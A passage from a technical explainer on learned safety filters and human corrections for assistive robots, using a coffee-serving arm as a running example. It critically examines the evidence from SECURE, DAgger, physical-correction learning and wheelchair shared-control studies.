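Suppose the cup must stay at least 0.20 m from the woman's hand. Then $h$ is the distance minus 0.20, and the developer sets $\alpha$ to 2 per second. At 0.30 m, $h$ is 0.10, so the arm may approach at up to 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 m/s. At 0.25 m it may approach at up to 0.10 m/s, and at 0.20 m it may not come any closer. If the arm always moves as fast as the condition allows, the distance left to the limit halves about every third of a second. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would halve these speeds but keep the 0.20 m limit, which might suit someone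 who startles easily.

The usual filter changes the policy's action as little as possible. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.15 m/s towards her hand and 0.10 m/s sideways when the cup is 0.25 m away, the filter cuts the speed towards her hand to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This is a hard constraint, unlike the soft one that only slowed the cup on its way over the laptop.

The robot also has to check the condition often enough to keep the cup within the limit. At five checks a second, the condition requires each step to leave at least 60% of $h$. If $\alpha$ were above 5 per second at that rate, a single step could take the cup past the limit and still satisfy the condition.

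The woman's movement also changes the distance. If she reaches for the cup at 0.50 m/s when it is 0.25 m away, the arm has to retreat at 0.40 m/s to keep the gap from closing faster than 0.10 m/s. If the arm cannot move that fast, none of its possible actions are permitted.

### A boundary 5 cm too close

Now suppose the filter has learned the boundary from examples and puts it at 0.15 m instead of 0.20 m.

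| Distance from her hand | Fastest approach with the correct boundary | Fastest approach with the learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.15 m | Must retreat at 0.10 m/s or more | 0 |

The error raises the permitted speed by 0.10 m/s at every distance. An arm moving at the maximum permitted speed gets from 0.30 m to the true limit in about half a second, then keeps moving towards 0.15 m. Every action satisfies the learned condition, so a log of the filter's decisions would not show the error.

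If the boundary is 5 cm too far out, the arm stops 0.25 m from her hand and cannot deliver the coffee when the only free spot for the cup is 0.22 m away. She would notice that mistake at the first serving, but she may not discover the dangerous mistake, a boundary set too near her hand, until the cup is already too close.

### Marking what is too close

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, developed SECURE, a system that learns $h$ from people who are not roboticists. SECURE collects examples from both sides of the boundary, so it doesn't have to infer prohibitions from ordinary demonstrations as constraint inference does. Users should not have to demonstrate harm such as a burn, so they mark near-dangerous states instead. The robot would have to pass through one of these states to reach a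 dangerous one, so avoiding them keeps it out of the dangerous states too.

In the coffee task, each user guided the arm by hand through the serving five times. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points. At each pause, the user moved their own arm around the robot to show safe and unsafe positions, and tilted the gripper to show safe and unsafe cup angles. Each user provided 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states this way in under an hour.

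A small neural network learns $h$ from these states by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{safe } s} \max(-h(s),\, 0) \;+\; \sum_{\text{near-dangerous } s} \max(h(s),\, 0)$$

The first sum grows when the network assigns a negative number to a safe state, and the second grows when it assigns a positive number to a near-dangerous one. The argument about the shell holds only if the shell has no gaps. If the woman marks positions to the left of the cup but none below it, the network has to extrapolate to the positions below, where her lap is.

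When the robot runs, the policy outputs a bell curve of possible actions. The filter draws a batch of actions from it, predicts where each would lead and checks whether the action meets the condition on $h$. If more than 10% of the batch passes, the filter averages the actions that passed. For example, if the cup is 0.25 m away and the batch contains approach speeds of 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22 m/s, only the two slowest pass and the arm moves at 0.08 m/s. The usual filter would have chosen 0.10 m/s, so averaging leaves a little room for error.

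An average of safe actions can be unsafe. One permitted movement may pass to the left of the user's hand and another to the right, so that their average heads straight for the hand. The filter therefore also tests the average and, if the average fails, uses the permitted action closest to it.

If too few actions pass, the filter widens the bell curve along the directions in which it has found danger, so that the next batch contains more movements that brake or back away. Without this step, the share of dangerous runs in a driving simulation was 68.2 percentage points higher, which cancelled nearly all the benefit of the filter.

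### How much danger the filter removed

The researchers compared SECURE with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In the driving simulation, a car had to reach a target among 16 randomly moving cars. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push a top-heavy block without toppling it. A real robot arm also cut tofu beside a person's arm, with the researchers as teachers.

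| Task | Completed without the filter | Dangerous without the filter | Completed with SECURE | Dangerous with SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (simulated) | 46.8% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 4.2% |
| Pushing a block (simulated) | 52.9% | 31.3% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Cutting tofu (real) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These are large reductions, and the robots completed at least as many tasks as before. The unfiltered knife robot "succeeded" eight times out of ten, although the knife touched the person's arm every time. Five of its ten training recordings showed the robot waiting until an arm had moved out of the way, but copying that behaviour did not prevent contact.

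The ten knife runs without contact are too few to rule out a true contact rate of up to about one in four. SECURE also received near-dangerous examples and a model of how the robot moves, which the unfiltered policies did not. A fairer test of the learning would also compare SECURE with a filter that uses a fixed, hand-written distance. In the driving task, the researchers generated the near-dangerous states with a distance threshold, so they could have given the filter that threshold directly.

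They tested the learning step alone on a simulated point robot for which the correct $h$ is known. After training on 1,600 correctly labelled states, the network classified nine million others. It classed 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe and 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. The test states covered a regular grid, but a robot visits some states far more often than others, so the 4.1% is not the share of journeys that would end in a collision. If the errors lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, a robot working close to a person will meet them more often than these percentages indicate.

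### Wrong and missing labels

People sometimes label positions wrongly. To imitate this, the SECURE paper swaps some of the safe and unsafe labels before training. It describes the system as robust even when half the labels are wrong, but its own results do not support this claim.

| Labels swapped | Driving: completed | Driving: collisions | Block: completed | Block: toppled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
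| None | 52.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 44.0% | 8.3% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

When half the labels are swapped at random, safe and dangerous positions are equally likely to be labelled "unsafe". Apart from chance imbalances, such data contain no information about the boundary, so the low accident rates in the last row must come from something other than learning it.

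The filter may have blocked so much that the robot did very little. With a quarter of the labels swapped, at least 66% of the block-pushing runs ended with the block neither at the target nor on its side. A kitchen robot with this problem would hold the coffee and never deliver it. Results also varied widely between training runs. The completion rate of 64.7% had a standard deviation of 42.4 points, which suggests that some filters worked almost perfectly and others almost never. The block toppled in one in six runs when 10% of the labels were swapped, which may be the most realistic condition.

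Real mistakes are also less random than swapped labels. A woman with little feeling in her left hand might repeatedly mark positions on that side as safe when they are too close. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but hers would shift the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

Missing examples of danger did more harm in the driving task. The car collided in 5.0% of runs when there was one near-dangerous state for every two safe ones. With one for every four, the network classed every state as safe and the car collided in 73.7% of runs, about as often as without a filter. The block-pushing robot toppled the block in only 1.3% of runs at one to four, but in 37.0% at one to ten. Safe states are much easier to collect, since every ordinary serving produces them. A carer who records many servings but marks only a few near-dangerous positions could therefore make the filter worse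 by adding good demonstrations, unless the software corrects for the imbalance.

### Twelve people beside a filtered robot

The study with non-roboticists tested whether people could complete the whole process. Twelve participants taught the coffee task and marked their limits as described above. In a second session, the robot put a cup on the table while the participant reached for one of four books and turned to a given page. Each participant was served twelve times and rated each serving.

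The researchers trained the policy with behaviour cloning. They varied whether the policy's data came from the participant alone or from the whole group, and did the same for the filter's data.

| Policy data | Filter data | Task rating (of 105) | Safety rating (of 42) | Perceived safety rating (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Group | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
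| Group | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Group | Group | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Because the filter was on in every condition, high ratings may mean either that it protected people or that a slow arm putting down a cup feels safe anyway. A comparison with the filter switched off, using an empty cup, could have separated these explanations. The "safety" score in the table is also a rating. In the paper's summary, the researchers write that users taught the robot to avoid collisions and spills, but they base this on the ratings and do not report contacts, spills or closest distances for the 144 servings.

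They suggest that the third row shows the value of a personal filter. They acknowledge that none of the differences was statistically significant, and the other rows do not support the idea. Among people whose policy came from their own data, the personal filter got lower ratings than the group filter on all three measures. Averaged over both kinds of policy, personal filters scored 33.4 for safety and group filters 34.3.

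Participants favoured personal filters more clearly in their comments. One said that their personal filter was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". With the group filter, one person complained that the robot avoided a visible arm even from far away, and another felt that it was aiming the cup at their face.

The complaint about the face shows a limit on what the filters could learn. The robot's camera system located the wrist and elbow and represented the forearm as a cylinder. The state did not include the face or the lap, so no amount of marking could have taught either filter to avoid them.

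Ten of the twelve participants were men, and ten gave ages between 18 and 35. The paper doesn't mention any participants with a disability. To mark a boundary this way, a person must be able to move an arm freely around the robot and hold the arm still at a chosen distance. The woman in the kitchen may need her carer to do this. He would then be marking what feels too close to him, and he has the reflexes to pull back in time.

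The arm also stood still while people marked their limits, so their examples don't show how fast it may approach those limits. The maximum speed depends on $\alpha$, which the developer chooses, and on the slope of the learned $h$.

### Filters that work from camera images

Some dangers can't be calculated with a simple formula, as the distance to a forearm can. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. No formula gives the state of a floppy bag, so the filter uses images from two cameras and the position of the gripper. A world model replaces the usual model of the robot's motion. It is a network that compresses images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. A person labels recorded images as spilled or not spilled. The software uses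 these labels to learn a value for each situation that indicates whether the robot could still avoid a spill if it acted as safely as possible from then on.

Nakamura and colleagues show why training on such labels gives a poor barrier function. The labels record whether the sweets have spilled, not how close they are to spilling, so the network's output tends to stay at the same high value until just before a spill and then drop. Suppose $h$ were 1 everywhere beyond 0.20 m from the woman's hand and −1 within that distance. At five checks a second, the filter would let the arm approach from 0.30 m at almost 0.50 m/s, instead of 0.20 m/s, because the next position would still count as fully safe. SECURE's training also penalises only a wrong sign, so it does not prevent this sudden drop.

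To fix this, they penalise steep changes in the network's output, so that it falls gradually between safe and failed examples without extra labels. They also train the value function on the ordinary policy's movements as well as cautious ones. The table compares 60 trials each of their filter, no filter, and a filter that hands control to a cautious fallback policy whenever it predicts danger.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
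|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, with the smoothness penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Without the penalty, the gradual filter did no better than switching. The researchers had deliberately trained the policy on unsafe demonstrations as well as safe ones, so the 62% is not a typical accident rate. Sixty trials without a spill are consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

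The remaining stalls occur because the filter, by changing an action, can push the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered and the policy has not learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this by training the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along different paths. In the kitchen, the carer could show the robot both ways around the laptop, so that it can take one when the filter blocks the other.

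Retraining a filter for every new prohibition would be impractical at home. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user supply a picture of the forbidden outcome while the robot is in use, and the filter keeps the scene from becoming too similar to it. A carer might photograph an empty cup above the woman's laptop. In the experiment, an arm swept chocolates across a table, and the filter was meant to keep them out of the area shown in the picture. They came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. The method works only for pictures that resemble the world model's training data, which came from 1,300 recordings of the sweeping task, so it could fail with a new laptop in a new kitchen.

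Moving people are harder to protect. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a filter for a wheeled robot with a single colour camera. In simulation, a conventional filter was given the exact positions of the robot and the obstacles and corrected the robot's actions, and a network learned to reproduce these corrections from three recent images. The conventional filter counted a person only if they appeared in one of those images, since the network had no information about anyone else. The trained network outputs the corrected action directly, so nothing in it checks the inequality for $h$ while the robot is running. The team reports fewer collisions in real tests, but the filter would not protect a grandchild who comes up behind the robot.

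Developers may not need to build a safety filter from scratch for every robot. *CrossSafe* (2026) proposes a single learned safety function for robots with different bodies. Developers can also build filters on existing vision networks, although *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) found that these filters avoided collisions substantially better when researchers trained the networks further for this purpose.

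### Which guarantees survive

The standard proof for a barrier function shows that a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one, provided three main conditions hold. The function must be valid, meaning that it is negative in every unsafe state and that every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the inequality. The robot must also move as the model predicts, and the sensors must measure the state correctly. Learning the function, the model or the sensing from data puts the corresponding condition in doubt.

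Some systems learn only the policy. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter over a pre-trained vision-language-action model and calculates $h$ afresh from depth camera data, using an equation that makes it zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. In simulation, it raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The guarantee against collisions assumes that the camera data never show an obstacle as smaller than it is and that the motors follow the commanded speeds closely. Some collisions remained in simulation, so some assumption presumably failed. The guarantee also treats the held object as rigid, so it does not cover the coffee in a cup, and the filter does not account for how close this particular woman wants the cup to come.

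When $h$ comes from demonstrations, a proof is still possible if the examples are dense enough. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* for robots whose motion is fully known, using a bound on how sharply functions such as $h$ can change. If $h$ is a distance, it cannot fall by more than 1 cm when the cup moves 1 cm. Suppose $h$ is at least 3 cm at every example and no position is more than 2 cm from an example. Then $h$ is at least 1 cm everywhere in between. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extended the approach in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* to imperfect models of motion and sensing, provided the size of their errors is known.

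In a home, it is hard to collect enough examples to cover the robot's possible states densely. An arm with seven joints has ten million postures even if each joint can take only ten positions, and SECURE's participants supplied 5,000 states each. SECURE also needs a model of the robot's motion and assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe. It therefore offers "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees". These assurances rest on how often it failed in tests, which is weak evidence of how often it would fail in a different kitchen.

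If the motion model and perception are also learned, the strongest possible safety claim is a probability. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) measure a learned world model's errors on recordings held out of training, then plan with a margin large enough to cover nearly all of them. They handle errors in the detector of forbidden states the same way. To limit the chance of an uncovered prediction error to 5% over a serving of 120 steps, they would allow 0.05/120, or about 0.04%, per step. The method would then need at least 2,399 recorded steps to give a finite margin. The 5% limit holds only while the errors resemble those in the recordings. A glass cup or low winter sun could change the errors, but the margin would stay the same.

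Agrawal and colleagues use a similar calibration for a narrower purpose. For example, with 99 labelled examples of a forbidden outcome and a target of 90%, they would sort the examples by similarity and set the threshold to include the 90 most similar. The filter should then recognise at least 90% of such outcomes when they are observed. It must also predict them early enough to act, but the guarantee does not cover the network that makes these predictions. Nakamura and colleagues rule out formal guarantees for their filter because every part of it is learned. Yoo and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty about a person's speed, but say that it is not a probabilistic guarantee.

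A home robot could enforce two boundaries, one that the developer calculates from depth cameras and one that the woman teaches. Every action would have to satisfy both conditions, so her boundary could make the arm keep a greater distance but never a smaller one. Mistakes in her examples would leave her uncomfortable or without her coffee, but collision protection would still depend on the cameras and motors. The arm can always satisfy both conditions by standing still as long as nothing else moves, but when she reaches out suddenly, it may have no action that satisfies either.

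## Corrections during and after execution

Carers and therapists give demonstrations, state rules and mark boundaries before the robot serves coffee. Corrections come while the arm is moving or just after it has stopped. They can teach the robot what to do once a serving has started to go wrong, which good demonstrations leave out.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy copies the carer well but drifts 1 cm to the left near the coffee machine. The carer never held the cup there, so the policy's next action is partly a guess and may take the cup further from the recorded path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The total expected cost is $J(\pi)$ for the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the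 demonstrator. If the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the robot has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may do badly at every remaining step. For a serving of 120 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound allows 14.4 extra bad steps, even though the policy agrees with the carer 99.9% of the time. Doubling the length of the serving quadruples that number. This is the worst case, and many tasks produce fewer extra bad steps, but the bound is tight because on some tasks the number does grow with the square of $T$.

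For the cost to grow only in proportion to $T$, two conditions have to hold. The policy must have the low error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets itself into, and not just in the demonstrator's. A single wrong action must also add no more than $u$ to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

With $u = 1$, the bound for the same serving drops from 14.4 bad steps to 0.12. If the carer would need three steps to bring a drifting cup back, $u$ is 3 and the bound is 0.36. But if the wrong action spills the coffee on the woman's lap, nobody can undo it. Counting every later step as bad then makes $u$ as large as 120, which brings the bound back to 14.4. Practice in recovering therefore helps when someone can undo the mistake, but the most important limits in care concern irreversible mistakes like this spill.

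### Asking for corrections where the robot goes wrong

To get the low error rate in the right situations, Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action he would have taken in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier examples, retrain, and go back to step 2.

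After the last round, the developer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best. The demonstrator can also control some steps in the early rounds, so that a poor policy does not keep the robot in situations that a better one would never reach.

The proof that DAgger achieves the slower growth also assumes that the training error is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. It also requires that some policy of the chosen type fit all the collected examples well, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to $uT$.

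In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A policy trained only on a person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A player trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because no example showed how to get away from one. DAgger's later rounds included examples of being stuck, and the player learned to free itself.

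A carer would find the procedure demanding. Fifteen laps of about 1,000 examples each, at five steering commands a second, would take about 50 minutes of continuous attention. The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but in a kitchen the carer would have to use cold water and an empty chair, as in any other test, to keep the robot's mistakes from doing harm. Even then, the carer would probably rather grab the robot's arm than keep naming the right action while the robot does something else.

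### What a push teaches

Most robots that work in contact with people yield to a push and return to the planned path when the person lets go. If a robot arm carries a cup too high, the user has to hold it down all the way across the table, and again the next time. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) bring together work they began publishing in 2017, in which the robot treats a push as evidence of what the person wants.

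The robot starts with a set of cost weights and plans the path with the lowest cost. When the woman pushes the cup down, the software spreads the effect of her push smoothly along the path, leaving its two ends fixed. The result is an estimate of the path she would prefer. The software then compares the features $\Phi$ of the two paths and shifts the weights $w$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi_{\text{planned}} - \Phi_{\text{corrected}}\big)$$

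The step size $\alpha$ determines how much one push counts. (Losey and colleagues write the rule for rewards, which reverses the signs.) The robot plans again with the new weights and continues along the new path. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and the push has these effects:

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Change in cost weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height of the cup | 0.40 m | 0.25 m | 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = +0.30 |
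| Length of the path | 0.90 m | 0.95 m | 2 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.10 |

The software now penalises height more, so the arm will carry the cup lower, as she wanted. But her push also bent the path and made it 5 cm longer, so the software lowers the penalty on length as if she minded long routes less, which she did not intend. If the weight on length started at 1, five pushes with the same side effect would halve it, and the arm would start taking detours she had not asked for.

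The remedy is to update only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. Here that is height, which changed by 0.15 compared with 0.05 for length, so the weight on length does not change. This works only if the features are on comparable scales. If the developer measured height in metres and length in centimetres, the changes would be 0.15 for height and 5 for length, and the robot would wrongly update the weight on length.

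Losey and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated person who wanted the coffee lower but tended to pull it towards her body by accident. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result. Updating one feature at a time assumes that the largest change is the intended one. If the woman lowers the cup by 5 cm and accidentally draws it 10 cm closer to her face, the robot will learn only to bring it closer.

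Each push also counts separately, which loses information when several pushes are related. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from the whole series. In its example, robot arms carry a bag and must keep it clear of the cabinets without squashing it. A push that moves the bag away from a cabinet may squash it, and a later push may correct this, so neither push alone shows what the person wants.

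In a study with a real robot arm, ten people aged 18 to 34 with technical backgrounds corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They spent less effort and less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then went back to its plan, and the difference was clear in all three tasks ($p < 0.0001$). The researchers had shown participants the path to aim for, since they could not observe anyone's private preferences. The results are therefore good evidence that people can convey a known aim by pushing, but weaker evidence about people who are still working out what they find uncomfortable.

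### A preference, and no constraint

A robot that has learned from pushes to go around the laptop has no rule against passing over it. Suppose the robot picks the route with the lowest score, where the score is the route's length in metres plus 0.5 times the share of the route above the laptop, and it learned the 0.5 from the woman's pushes. It will still pass over the laptop if going around adds more than half a metre.

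| Route | Length | Share above the laptop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.90 m | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| Around it | 1.05 m | 0 | 1.05 |
| Around it and a shopping bag | 1.30 m | 0 | 1.30 |

On most days, the arm goes around the laptop, and she may reasonably conclude that it has understood. Then the carer leaves a shopping bag on the table. The detour now has a penalty of 1.30, while the path over the laptop has a penalty of 1.10, so the arm carries the coffee over the laptop. A constraint would have made the arm take the longer route, whereas more pushes would only raise the weight. Using a weight makes the robot harder to predict, because its behaviour stays the same for weeks and then changes when something blocks the usual route.

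As with rewards learned from demonstrations, the developer's choice of features matters. If no feature measures the distance to her lap, a push away from it will change the weight on height or length instead.

A robot can treat a correction as a constraint only if someone says it is one. After the serving, the robot could show her the corrected stretch of the path and ask whether the change applies this time, usually or always. If she answered "always", it would store the correction as a rule for a safety filter to enforce. It would treat the other two answers as preferences. Answering one question per correction is much less work than pushing the robot enough times to make a weight large enough to be reliable.

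### Correcting a fast arm from a distance

Touching a robot arm becomes less safe as the arm speeds up, and deliberate pushes become harder for the software to distinguish from accidental knocks. For both reasons, Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022), in *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, had people correct the robot with a gamepad. The person first guides the arm through the task once by hand, then uses the gamepad to adjust the path, speed and gripper opening while the robot repeats the task. The software also applies each adjustment to nearby points on the path. Training took 97 seconds on average, including 11 for the demonstration and about 7 for the corrections themselves. The trained robots picked up an object without stopping and set it down in the right place in 41 of 50 attempts.

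Ten people aged 23 to 28 who were not robotics experts also tried it. When they could adjust the speed separately from the path, their demonstrations lasted 13 seconds on average and the finished movements 3.4 seconds. When the researchers asked for fast demonstrations, the fastest anyone managed by hand was 3.9 seconds. Corrections can therefore produce movements faster than any participant could demonstrate. This is an advantage for someone with limited strength or reach, but it also means that nobody has performed the final movement safely. A cup that stays level during a 13-second demonstration may spill when the arm covers the same path in a quarter of the time.

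Mészáros and colleagues also reduced compounding errors without collecting more examples. Their software constantly pulls the arm towards positions from the demonstration. With this pull, the robot succeeded in 95% of 20 attempts, compared with 45% without it. The arm stops if it is too far from those positions for the policy to guide it.

They tested this by putting the object in 20 new places. The robot succeeded unaided in 13, succeeded in another three after a person guided the arm back to familiar positions, and failed in the other four. In two of the failures, the object stood higher than in training, and after picking it up the robot got stuck against the table while following a path that ran below the surface. Stopping in unfamiliar positions is a sensible default, but the arm can also do damage in familiar ones.

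### Demonstrations that decide what a user can correct

In shared control, the person and the robot steer at the same time. The person usually has fewer controls than the robot has ways to move, so someone has to decide what a knob or joystick changes. Two projects have used demonstrations to help make that decision.

Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, add the user's correction to the robot's own motion. They reason that users will probably need to vary whatever experts varied between demonstrations, so their software looks for the quantities that changed together most. In six demonstrations of cleaning a curved surface, the main pattern, pressing harder while spinning the tool faster and moving more slowly, accounted for 86% of the variation. The software assigned that combination to one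 knob. A second task, cleaning next to a raised edge, also needed sideways corrections, so users had a device that moves in three directions.

Nine people aged 18 to 31 used the system to remove paint and marker pen.

| Task | Colour removed without corrections | Colour removed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Open surface, one knob | 77% | 90% |
| Next to the raised edge, three directions | 57% | 96% |

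Participants could also run the robot backwards, and all of them did so to make at least one extra pass, so some of the gain may come from cleaning the same spot twice. Two people hit the raised edge and tore the cleaning towel during practice, but nobody did so in the recorded trials. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves, and the setting was aircraft manufacturing.

In the kitchen, the approach would let the woman correct only what varied between the carer's servings. Suppose the height of the cup varied with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The normal range of the control is three standard deviations, so she could raise or lower the cup by 9 cm. If she pushes further, the control stiffens but the correction keeps growing for as long as she pushes, so the demonstrated range does not limit her. But if the carer always kept the same distance from her lap, she could not use the control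 to increase it, even though his consistency might be the best sign that the distance matters. Hagenow and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle corrections to things that never varied, such as avoiding a new obstacle.

On one wheelchair-mounted robot arm, by contrast, demonstrations help to set limits that the user's commands cannot cross. Quere (2024), in *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots*, calls these limits active constraints. When the user pours a drink, the robot keeps the bottle over the glass and the user controls only the tilt, which determines how much comes out. To create the constraints, software fits geometric shapes to recorded movements, such as the path of a handle as a cabinet door opens. A skill designer then builds the constraints into the steps of a task. A later version fits a tube around the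 demonstrated movements. The tube confines the robot's hand more or less tightly depending on the demonstrations, and the user can adapt it.

People with and without motor impairments have used the arm for sequences of everyday tasks in a laboratory, in participants' homes and at CYBATHLON, a competition for assistive technology. The limits on the hand's movement are true constraints, unlike the weights that a push changes. They still let the user overfill the glass, because she decides how much she wants.

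### Learning how to help one particular driver

A carer can show a robot how to help someone do a task, rather than how to do the task itself. Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli (2025), in *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs*, studied this for drivers whose hands shake, weaken or pull to one side. An assistant with a second joystick takes over the steering when the driver presses a button for help. A neural network trained on these episodes predicts the assistant's steering from the last two seconds of the driver's commands and the wheelchair's laser scans.

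The experiments took place in simulation, with software playing both the driver and the assistant. The table gives averages over five laps of a course that the network had not seen in training.

| Measure | No impairment | Impairment | Impairment with learned help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per lap | 179.3 s | 325.7 s | 247.9 s |
| Distance from the planned path | 8.7 cm | 23.0 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Time spent clearing collisions | 2.0% | 23.3% | 3.6% |
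| Rescues by an instructor | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The help also improved all four measures for four other simulated impairments. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the simulated assistant used the driver's commands from before the software distorted them, which always showed where the driver wanted to go. A real carer has to guess this, and the network would learn the wrong guesses too.

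Schettino and colleagues then swapped the networks of two drivers. Lap times were 35.5% and 31.2% longer than with no help, because the wheelchair often steered into the wrong room, such as the bathroom instead of the kitchen. Yet the share of time spent clearing collisions still fell by 58.9% and 42.3%, because the networks had learned to recognise walls and doorways from the laser scans, which worked for any driver. A mismatched network can therefore make a wheelchair safer but less predictable, and counting only collisions would not reveal the wrong turns.

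### Corrections to large pre-trained models

A carer who starts with a pre-trained vision-language-action model can use the same loop as DAgger. He lets the model serve the coffee and takes over when it goes wrong, and a developer then trains the model further on the recordings. These recordings cover the situations the model gets into in this kitchen, which the original data cannot.

A carer's corrections are also a tiny share of the data the model has learned from. Twenty takeovers of three seconds each make one minute of data, about one part in 100,000 of the roughly 1,700 hours that the Toyota team used for pre-training. If the developer simply adds them to the existing training data, they will have almost no effect. Repeating them many times or training on them separately gives them more influence, but the model may then get worse at things the carer did not correct.

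If the seconds before a takeover stay in the training data unlabelled, the model will learn to make the mistake and then recover from it. The developer can cut them out or label them as mistakes, as annotators did for π0.7, but neither option gives the model a rule against the mistake. Labelling keeps more of the data, which matters when the carer has supplied only a minute of it.

### Late, tired and impossible corrections

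These methods work best when the person notices a problem at once and can act on it. Suppose the cup moves at 0.25 m/s and the woman needs a second to see that it is too close and reach the arm, by which time it has travelled another 25 cm. Cost weights apply to the whole path, so a late push can still shift them in the right direction. A method that corrects individual positions will store her correction 25 cm too far along the path, although spreading it to neighbouring points helps a little.

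Some participants in Hagenow and colleagues' study turned the knob before the tool reached a heavily painted area. Others waited to see the result, then reversed the robot and tried again with more force. The second strategy suits paint, but reversing the arm cannot undo a coffee spill. In a home, it would be safer to replay the serving afterwards with an empty cup and let the user correct it then, at a speed they can keep up with.

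The robot learns less from a weaker person's push, because in Losey and colleagues' method the estimated path bends in proportion to the force. If the woman pushes half as hard as in the example, the mean height falls by 0.075 m instead of 0.15 m, and the weight on height rises by 0.15 instead of 0.30. She would have to push twice as often as a stronger person to get the same result. The arm also resists her. The researchers keep this resistance so that people can feel where the planned path runs and whether they still need to correct it. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, holding the cup 15 cm below its path takes 15 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 1.5 kg bag.

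*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes people as weighing the improvement from a correction against the effort of making it. On that account, someone who tires easily will correct only the worst faults. A developer could raise the step size for her, but this would also amplify accidental knocks. Alternatively, the robot could ignore how hard she pushes and learn only from the direction of each correction, as in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020). That method is meant for people who can tell whether a movement is right but can neither write down the cost weights nor demonstrate the path they want.

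Strength and control also change during the day. Schettino and colleagues note that impairments that vary over time are common, but their simulator does not yet support them. A network trained on a driver's steering in the morning might fit her poorly in the evening, and their tests with swapped networks show how much a poor fit can reduce performance.

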